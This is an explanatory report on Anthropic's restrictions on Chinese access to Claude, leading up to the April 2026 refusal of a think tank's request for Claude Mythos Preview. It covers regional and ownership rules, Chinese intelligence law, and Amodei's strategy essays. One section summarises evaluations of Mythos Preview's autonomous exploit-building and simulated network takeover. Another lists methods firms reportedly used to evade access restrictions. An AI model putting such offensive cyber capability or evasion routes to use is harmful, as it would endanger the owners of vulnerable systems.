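# Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese access to its models, up to the 2026 Mythos refusal

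## What Claude Mythos is and how Anthropic decides who may use its models

Anthropic is an American company, founded in 2021, that makes the Claude family of AI models. It does not offer Claude in mainland China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that Chinese companies control. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a small group of chosen organisations instead of selling the model to the public. The same month, at an unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked for access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic refused. Writers often call this a request from the Chinese government, but the reporting on the meeting does not establish that.

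### How Anthropic sells Claude

Individuals use Claude through a website and apps, and can pay for subscriptions such as Claude Pro. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover this use. Separate commercial terms cover the API, which lets a customer's software send text to Claude and get text back. Businesses can also buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026).

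All of this is hosted access, meaning that the model runs on the provider's computers and the customer never receives its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, let anyone download their models, and Fortune (2026) noted that people who do so avoid control by both developers and governments. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so it can refuse customers, monitor use and close accounts.

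Even when a strong model's weights stay on the provider's computers, a customer with ordinary access can copy some of its abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. This technique is called distillation. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to use Claude to train AI models or build competing products, and the company named distillation as one of its concerns when it tightened its rules on China in 2025.

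Those terms are a private contract. An export control, by contrast, is a government rule that restricts the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and a company must obey it whatever its own policy. The US government did not impose one on Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until June 2026, about two months after the refusal in Singapore.

### What Mythos Preview could do

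A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. Mythos Preview could both find vulnerabilities and build exploits unaided. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model when it announced Mythos Preview, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to build an exploit unaided.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. They used a set of flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the part of its Firefox browser that runs the code inside web pages. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and, in 29 further cases, gained control of the processor's registers, a large step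 towards a working exploit.

A second test covered roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into the code and graded the worst crash it could cause. The scale ran from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

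Mythos Preview's users needed little skill or money, which may be especially relevant to a dispute about access. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one 27 years old that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.

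Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and outsiders could check few of the individual findings at the time. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes for some of them. Once the details are released, readers can use the hashes to confirm that the company held the evidence when it said it did.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that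 would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had a foothold in the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control environment. The institute tested a newer version in May, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer version completed the company network in 6 of 10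 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos's hacking abilities were an unintended result of general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. The same improvements made the model better at both repairing and attacking software. In the long run, they expected such models to help defenders more than attackers, because developers could find and fix bugs before releasing new code. In the short run, they thought attackers could have the advantage if AI companies were careless about release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks was a primary reason for holding back a general release.

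Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave selected organisations the use of Mythos Preview for defensive security work, so that defenders would have a head start. It named eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. None of the eleven is Chinese. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but the announcement did not name them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial total at roughly 50.

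Members got hosted access through Anthropic's API or a cloud company. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised the model on launch day as part of the programme. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million received.

Anthropic said at the launch that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it hoped to release models of the same strength widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In June 2026 it said that it did not yet have robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

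### Three filters on access

Anyone who wanted to use Mythos Preview in April 2026 had to pass three tests: location, ownership and selection. Anthropic applies the first two to every Claude model and the third only to restricted ones.

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists the countries and territories where people may use the service, and China is not among them. Anthropic's consumer terms make compliance with its regional policy a condition of use. In practice, Anthropic has required Claude Pro subscribers to be physically in a supported location and to log in with a phone number from one. For access through its cloud, Microsoft requires a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells the models.

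Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Under its September 2025 rule, a company in a supported location such as Singapore or Frankfurt is ineligible if companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China own more than half of it, directly or through intermediaries.

Selection differs in that an applicant cannot pass just by meeting published conditions. Microsoft told its customers that access to Mythos Preview was "granted solely at Anthropic's discretion", with priority for defensive security work. An American hospital with no foreign owners would have met the location and ownership conditions, but would not have had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 unless Anthropic had selected it. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group of unauthorised users from a private online forum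 still got into the model on the day of the launch.

Anthropic has kept the selection test for later models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as open only to vetted organisations, while the public can use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work.

A think tank with its offices in mainland China is ineligible because of its location, regardless of who controls it or whether it does defensive security work. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show why Anthropic said no. It could have applied a years-old rule, its new policy of choosing Mythos users one by one, or some reason particular to the request.

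### From the first regional limits to the refusal

- 2023: Anthropic opens its Claude 2 chatbot to users in 95 countries. China is not on the list, and neither, as VentureBeat pointed out, is Canada.
- 4 September 2025: in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company adds the ownership rule. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that firms based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were already unable to use its commercial services.
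- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- April 2026: the Chinese think tank representative reportedly asks for access in Singapore, and Anthropic refuses.

The 2023 entry is weak evidence of a policy aimed at China. Anthropic was still expanding country by country, and a spokesperson told VentureBeat that it was working to bring Claude to Canada as soon as possible. China's absence was plainly deliberate by September 2025, when Anthropic attributed its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and named China as an adversarial nation.

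It remains unclear whether the refusal continued Anthropic's earlier policy or extended it. The existing location rule would have been enough to exclude a Chinese institute from any Claude model, which suggests continuity. But Anthropic had never before withheld a model from nearly everyone because of its hacking ability, and it may have treated a Chinese request for that model as more serious than a request for an ordinary subscription.

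The other question is whether the US government had a part in the refusal. Anthropic said at the launch that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Nine days later, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported talks about using Mythos Preview inside the federal government, while the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The Next Web reported that the White House later opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, partly out of concern about misuse and partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own work. This shows that officials in Washington cared who got the model, but not that they were behind the answer Anthropic gave in Singapore.

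## What Anthropic's written rules say about China

Until September 2025, Anthropic's written rules on China covered where people used Claude and set no published limit on who could own a customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) let businesses use Claude only in countries and regions the company supported. Anthropic (2024) set the same condition that March in its terms for customers of Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models. The company calls its regional rules the Supported Regions Policy. Anthropic also warned in an older set of consumer terms for Europe that it sometimes rejected orders from countries where it did not offer the service.

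### The list of supported places

The policy lists the places where people may use Claude, so Anthropic could exclude China without naming it. China is missing from both the 2023 list and the current one, and Anthropic seems never to have listed it.

The 95 countries listed in VentureBeat's 2023 article *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* include Taiwan and Singapore but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or any member of the European Union. By April 2026 the list on Anthropic's help site had grown to more than 170 countries and territories. The additions included Canada, all 27 EU members, and undemocratic countries such as Vietnam, Laos and Turkmenistan. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau were still missing. A slow rollout could explain their absence in 2023, but not why they were still excluded after so many other countries had been added.

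The rules for individuals depend on where they are. *I am outside of Claude.ai's supported locations*, an Anthropic help page from before the ownership rule, includes a location and phone-number test. *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, a later page that covers all users of the Claude website, repeats it. Neither page mentions nationality, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and has a Singaporean number passes, while a German engineer posted to Shanghai does not.

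### The statement of 4 September 2025

A large Chinese company could easily get around a location rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore or Ireland, where its staff could use Claude without breaking the rule. Anthropic wrote in its September 2025 statement that companies from restricted regions were doing this. To prevent it, Anthropic added a general test of control, followed by a numerical threshold.

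The general test covers "companies or organizations whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where Anthropic does not permit its products, and it bars them wherever they operate. The word "organizations" extends the test beyond businesses, so a research foundation could fail it. The control, which Anthropic did not define, has to come through ownership. A Singapore firm that earned most of its revenue from one Chinese customer might do whatever that customer wanted, but the customer's influence would not come from an ownership stake.

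China is only an example in this sentence. The test applies to every place where Anthropic does not permit its products, including Hong Kong and Macau. A British retailer owned by a Hong Kong conglomerate is therefore ineligible on the plain wording, even if nobody in mainland China has a stake in either company.

The threshold comes next. The ban "includes" any entity in which companies "headquartered in unsupported regions" hold more than 50%, whether directly or through intermediaries. Three details of the wording matter:

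- *"Includes".* Majority ownership is enough to bar a firm, but the firm may also fail the general test with less. Anthropic's commercial terms have a clause on interpretation under which "including" does not limit what comes before it.
- *"More than 50%".* A joint venture that a Chinese and a French company own in equal halves falls just short of the threshold. Whether it is eligible then depends on the general test, and so on who really runs it.
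- *"Headquartered".* The place of incorporation doesn't matter. Many large Chinese groups have a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, and a rule based on registration would have missed them. The same wording seems to let through a company that was founded in China but has really moved its head office to Singapore, unless its owners are still in China.

Some news coverage made the rule sound broader than it was. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were cut off along with "any portfolio companies". But that phrase would include a start-up in which Tencent holds 10%, a stake that would not normally give it control. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* was more careful, reporting only that the three groups could be affected. It added that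 the rule covers organisations that use Claude through a cloud service.

### Where the rule sits in the current terms

The current version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* has no clause on ownership. It incorporates the Supported Regions Policy by reference and requires customers and their users to comply with it, which is presumably how the ownership rule binds them. But Anthropic describes that policy in its index of legal documents only as the countries and regions where it currently offers its products, and the list on its help site doesn't mention owners either. The September 2025 statement remains the main public source for the wording of the ownership test.

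The regional policy also applies to customers' users, so a Singapore company that builds a chatbot on Claude may not offer it to people in Shanghai, even if the company itself is eligible.

Under the contract, customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude. Anthropic may suspend an account if it "reasonably believes" that a customer or one of its users is breaking the regional policy, without first proving it. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem. It may also end any customer's contract without cause on 30 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore drop a firm that passes the ownership test, or drop a borderline one without deciding whether it passes.

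A separate clause bars customers from providing access to people or countries where US or other applicable law prohibits it, and lets Anthropic terminate immediately if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to serve a customer. This clause would apply even if Anthropic had no policy on China, and its effect changes whenever the government changes its rules, as when Washington restricted Fable 5 in June 2026.

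### A worked example

Suppose a company headquartered in China owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns 55% of an Irish firm. The table also covers a firm with two Chinese corporate shareholders and a Singapore firm owned by Chinese individuals.

| Firm | Owners | Over the 50% threshold? | Does the text settle the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore firm | One Chinese company, 60% | Yes | Yes, it is ineligible |
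| Irish firm | The Singapore firm, 55% | Yes if one follows control link by link; no if one multiplies the stakes | Not by the threshold alone, but the general test points to ineligible |
| Firm with two Chinese shareholders | Two Chinese companies, 30% each | Yes if one adds the stakes together | Almost; ineligible on the natural reading |
| Second Singapore firm | Chinese individuals, 100% | No, because the owners are not companies | No |

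The Irish firm is hard to classify because Anthropic did not explain how to measure indirect ownership. Multiplying the stakes along the chain (0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33) gives the Chinese company an indirect stake of 33%, which is below the threshold. But if control is judged by who holds the majority at each link, the Irish firm counts as Chinese-controlled, because the Chinese company can outvote everyone else in the Singapore firm, which can outvote everyone else in the Irish one.

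Anthropic's general test is about control, so the link-by-link method fits the statement much better than multiplication, which is better suited to working out who receives the profits. The Irish firm should therefore expect a refusal. It might have an argument if a shareholders' agreement gave its minority owners a real veto, but Anthropic would decide what "control" means.

If two Chinese shareholders each own 30% of a company, Anthropic's wording favours adding their stakes together, which gives 60%. Anthropic wrote "companies headquartered in unsupported regions", in the plural, and its general test is whether control comes from a jurisdiction, with no requirement for a single controlling owner. The case against adding the stakes is that neither shareholder has a majority, and they may be rivals who never vote together.

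The firm owned by individuals is the least certain of the four cases. The threshold counts only stakes held by companies, so a firm with no corporate shareholders cannot reach it. The general test has no such limit. If the owners live in Shanghai and run the firm from there, it is natural to say that the firm is subject to control from China. It is not natural to say so if they moved to Singapore ten years ago and still have Chinese passports, because Anthropic's statement concerns where control comes from and does not mention citizenship. The distinction matters in practice because many technology firms in Singapore have founders from mainland China.

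None of these puzzles affects a think tank in mainland China, which the location rule already excludes.

### US government rules on ownership

The US Treasury has already answered the same questions about chains and combined stakes in its sanctions rules. Under its 50 Percent Rule, in its present form since 2014, sanctions on a person or company extend to any entity in which sanctioned parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The Treasury counts individuals as well as companies and follows chains of ownership link by link. If all the Chinese owners in the worked example were under sanctions that block their property, the rule would cover all four firms. It would also cover an equal joint venture with a sanctioned company, because a stake of exactly half is enough. The Treasury counts only ownership, however, so control without a sufficient stake does not trigger the rule.

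The Commerce Department added a similar test to export controls with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. Restrictions already applied to companies on certain government lists, such as the Entity List of foreign organisations that need special export licences. The rule extended them to firms at least half owned by companies on those lists. Anthropic's statement came almost four weeks earlier, so Anthropic was not simply copying a published rule.

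The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the department suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Anthropic's rule is not tied to the trade talks, and the company kept it in force when the department suspended the Affiliates Rule.

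The larger difference is whose ownership counts. The Treasury and Commerce rules apply to owners named on the departments' lists, which leave out most Chinese companies, while Anthropic's rule depends on where the owner is based. The German subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese furniture maker can lawfully buy most American software, but it may not use Claude.

A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 comes closer to Anthropic's approach. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers. It covers companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. The department counts Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. The rule controls chips, not access to Claude,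 but it uses headquarters much as Anthropic's statement did 14 months earlier.

### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, also keeps its products out of China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were unavailable there. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API and warns that anyone who uses or offers access to the API elsewhere may lose their account. The two companies' lists differ. Afghanistan, for example, is on OpenAI's but not on Anthropic's.

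So excluding China by location was ordinary practice among the leading American developers, but Anthropic's ownership rule was unusual. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in the AI industry, called it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company. "Public" matters here because a company can turn away Chinese-owned customers one at a time without announcing a rule, and outsiders would have difficulty finding out.

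### How Anthropic has applied the rules

Three cases from 2026 involve staff in Hong Kong. In April, after consulting Anthropic, the investment bank Goldman Sachs stopped its bankers there from using any Anthropic product. Now Finance's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude*, citing the Financial Times, reported that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had never officially supported Claude in Hong Kong.

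JPMorgan followed in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, again citing the Financial Times, wrote that the bank removed Claude from the models approved for its Hong Kong employees because of the wording of Anthropic's usage terms. As a launch partner in Project Glasswing, JPMorgan had been among the first to get Mythos Preview. Two months later its Hong Kong staff could not use even an ordinary Claude model, so the location rule seems to apply even to trusted customers.

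In both of these cases the bank itself cut off its staff. Now Finance, citing Bloomberg, reported that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX lost access to its corporate Claude account, and that in early August it stopped offering Claude to employees based in Hong Kong or travelling through China. The account has since been restored. OKX said that some of its Hong Kong staff might not have fully complied with Anthropic's geographic policy, and that it would send their AI requests to other models. The commercial terms provide for roughly this sequence, in which Anthropic suspends a customer and restores the service once the customer fixes the problem.

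All three companies broke the location rule, so we can learn little from their cases about the newer ownership rule. Anthropic expected the ownership rule to reduce its revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware. That estimate suggests that Chinese-controlled firms had been buying Claude in quantity.

Some Chinese companies apparently kept using Claude after the rule took effect. In July 2026, ten months later, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese companies, including the payments group Ant, had used workarounds to access Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) also named ByteDance and described the use of overseas entities and cloud services. Free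 Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* listed Microsoft's Azure cloud and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, among the methods. These articles appear to rest on the same Financial Times reporting, which relied on unnamed sources, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Anthropic's response does support that reporting, since the company said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

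Detection has also caused friction with users. Hale (2026) reported in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that Claude Code had been tracking whether people were using it from China, and that Alibaba had told its employees to stop using it. Alibaba is ineligible by both location and ownership, so it would have had little reason to issue the ban unless some employees were using Claude Code anyway. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused entities linked to Alibaba of distilling Claude, which is a separate matter from this everyday use.

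The gap between text and practice was widest in Hong Kong. The territory was not on Anthropic's list of supported countries in 2023, yet Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan both had Claude on their approved lists for Hong Kong staff until the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic either did not notice or did not enforce the rule. Under the contract, Anthropic "may" suspend a customer who breaks the regional policy, but it does not have to.

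The wording is even weaker evidence of motive, because a company could have written the same 50% threshold whether it feared Chinese espionage or mainly wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

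## The reasons Anthropic has given

Anthropic gave its fullest explanation for excluding Chinese-controlled companies in the September 2025 statement that introduced the ownership rule. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been arguing since 2024 that democracies should keep a lead over China in AI. His early essays were mainly about computer chips. By May 2026 the company was applying the same reasoning to the use of its models.

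### The argument of September 2025

In the statement, Anthropic reasoned in four steps:

1. Companies under the control of an authoritarian state such as China face laws that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.
2. They find it difficult to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer, so a subsidiary in Singapore is as exposed as its parent in Shenzhen.
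3. With access to Claude, they could build applications and services that end up serving Chinese military and intelligence agencies.
4. They could also use Claude to improve their own AI, for instance by distillation, and compete worldwide with technology companies from the United States and its allies.

Anthropic's worry about competition does not depend on its claims about Chinese law. A Chinese AI developer has a commercial reason to copy a stronger model, even without an order from an intelligence officer. So if Anthropic had misread Chinese law completely, it would still have had a reason to refuse Alibaba. It would have had little reason to refuse a Chinese-owned hotel chain, because the only concern that applies there is that an intelligence agency could in principle compel the chain to share its access to Claude.

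As evidence of military use, Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that many Chinese companies were helping the army with AI, for uses ranging from underwater drones to combat decisions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's paper on competition between the US and China, added that the army was already using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Chinese military clearly buys AI from commercial firms. But an army that can use DeepSeek loses little when it cannot get Claude, unless Claude is much better at something the army wants. Anthropic was more likely to have such an advantage in April 2026, when it had Mythos Preview, than in September 2025.

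### What China's intelligence law requires

Anthropic did not name the laws it meant. The best-known candidate is the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (as translated in Tanner, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The law also requires agencies to act lawfully and respect the rights of individuals and organisations (Article 8), and it lets anyone report an agency that oversteps its powers (Article 27).

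Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, reads the 2017 law broadly. A 2014 law had obliged people to help stop foreign spies, and in Tanner's view the 2017 law obliges them to help China's own. The 2017 law does not define "intelligence", gives no right to refuse, and leaves open whether a refusal counts as obstruction. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* points to rules from late 2017 under which the authorities treat a refusal to give required help with counter-espionage as intentional obstruction, but those rules belong to the 2014 law.

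In 2024, Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued for a much narrower reading of Article 7. He thought it far from clear that the article was meant to make anyone take an active part in gathering information. The law has penalties for obstructing agencies but none for declining to help, and the phrase "according to law" means that other statutes also apply, such as the one on personal data. Article 11 describes the intelligence that agencies should collect as information about conduct by foreign-linked groups that endangers China. On this reading, an agency has much firmer grounds to question a company about a suspected foreign spy than to use its Claude account to attack a foreign power grid.

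Whether China's intelligence law reaches subsidiaries abroad matters most for the ownership rule. When Western governments were deciding whether to trust the telecoms company Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun gave an opinion that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and employees were outside the law's territorial reach. The Financial Times quoted Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, as saying that organisations had to assist intelligence work but that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. However, Carlsson (2025) argues in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national centre for research on China, that nothing in the law prevents it from covering a whole Chinese group, since a company's nationality normally follows the seat of its parent. Carlsson adds that the parent can instruct its subsidiaries to cooperate.

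The drafting history doesn't settle the dispute. A draft from May 2017 named "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text has only "organisations" and "citizens". Tanner sees the change as a concession that may have brought foreign businesses some relief. Carlsson thinks the drafters deliberately chose the general term "organisations" so that no kind of organisation would be exempt.

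The two camps disagree less about practice than about the text of the law. Carlsson attributes the duty to the party-state's power and to custom, and thinks the law only confirmed what Chinese citizens already had to do. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, reviewed a second legal opinion that Huawei had commissioned. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he concluded that China could still force the company to build a backdoor. Even Daum accepted that a direct request from the security services would be hard to refuse. Anthropic's premise would therefore be easier to defend if it were about political power rather than "legal requirements".

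Much of this literature is about Huawei, which sold equipment that a foreign government might exploit. In Anthropic's case, the Chinese company is the customer. It can give the government its login or whatever it has produced with Claude, though it cannot put a backdoor in the model. Handing these over takes less technical skill than tampering with a phone network and leaves less for outsiders to discover, so Anthropic's worry is somewhat more plausible than the legal debate alone would suggest.

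The argument about subsidiaries makes no difference for a think tank in mainland China. Article 7 applies to such a think tank because it is an organisation on Chinese territory, and the only remaining disagreement is over what kind of help the state may demand.

### From chips to models

Amodei set out the underlying strategy, which he called "entente," in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, build the technology quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that accepted its terms. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. He argued mainly that winning such a race could be as dangerous as losing it, because nobody yet knows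 how to control the systems it would produce.

In January 2025 DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost, and critics of the US chip controls took this as evidence that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay whose opening appears in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, calling the controls "even more existentially important" than a week earlier. He thought that if China matched the US in AI, it could put more talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. But he distinguished the company from the Chinese state, and NBC DFW reported that he did not see DeepSeek "themselves as adversaries".

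A year later, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a 38-page sequel to his 2024 essay. He put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first on a list of those who might use AI to seize power, because China combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies came second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies such as his own fourth. He wanted the US to sell the CCP no chips, chip-making tools or data centres. This would slow China down for a few years and give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully.

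Amodei did not list the use of American models among the things to withhold from the CCP, although Anthropic had been restricting it for four months under the ownership rule. In its May 2026 paper, however, Anthropic asked Washington to "restrict model access" as well as tighten chip controls. It wrote that Chinese developers kept up through two workarounds: they smuggled advanced chips or rented them abroad, and they distilled American models and used them as tools in their own research.

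Anthropic's tone had also hardened. It now described distillation by Chinese laboratories as "systematic industrial espionage" and stressed that the laboratories worked under the CCP's jurisdiction and control. In his 2025 essay, Amodei had treated DeepSeek's engineers more as talented competitors.

Amodei returned to the subject on 10 June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His main example was now Mythos Preview, which he wrote had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become strategically important tools. He wanted independent testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe releases. On foreign policy, he proposed that democracies share supply chains while denying their adversaries access, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

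Amodei's aim changed little over these two years. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, called the January 2026 essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier writing. The means did change. In 2024 the entente was about hardware, but by the summer of 2026 it also covered whether a customer could log in. The company changed its sales policy first and its published strategy eight months later.

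### The claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic estimated in the May paper that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It wrote that it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US and its allies closed both workarounds. In the paper's favourable scenario, American laboratories release models in 2028 that are as large an advance as Mythos Preview was, and China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

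Anthropic's case rests mainly on computing power. The company cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% of NVIDIA's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study in which the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. These figures support the claim of a large hardware gap, but Anthropic did not calculate the 12-to-24-month range from them, so the range is best read as the company's judgement of what good policy could achieve.

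Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to argue that it matters who builds such a model first. If a Chinese laboratory had done so, Anthropic said, the CCP would have had first access to it and could have used it against critical American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* but saw "some validity" in this argument, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige a laboratory to tell the government first. He noted, however, that the rules are vague about who must report and which flaws count.

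Ding rejected most of the rest, beginning with the timetable. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the May paper put transformative AI in 2028. Ding called this a technology "always two years away from being two years away". But the dates had slipped by only one or two years over 16 months, which is a weak reason to call the forecast empty.

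Anthropic and Ding disagree more deeply about the speed of adoption. Anthropic expected a government to field a new military capability within weeks. Ding found that armies took decades to absorb earlier general technologies, such as electricity. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a year or two matters little, and the long-run drawbacks of controls matter more. One of Anthropic's examples is evidence against Ding's view, at least for software. With Mythos Preview, the Firefox developers fixed more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025. Attackers can presumably adopt such a tool just as fast, though adoption in drones and logistics may well take much longer.

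Ding also doubted that a larger American lead would make AI safer. Anthropic argues that developers in a close race skip precautions and that governments hesitate to regulate them. Ding cited theoretical work in which the effect depends on circumstances, and pointed out that tighter chip controls could damage the cooperation with China on safety that Anthropic says it wants. The company supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts "when possible", but believes such talks go best when America is far ahead. By that logic, Anthropic could talk with a Chinese think tank and still refuse it access to the model.

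### The revenue Anthropic gave up

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost the company an estimated low hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor relayed the estimate the day after the September 2025 statement, but did not name the executive or specify the period the estimate covered.

In October 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms and that it was "forgoing significant short-term revenue" to do so. He gave no figure then, but in February 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, he put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. All of these figures come from Anthropic. On both occasions, Amodei was also defending the company against critics in or close to the Trump administration, which gave him a reason to mention the lost revenue.

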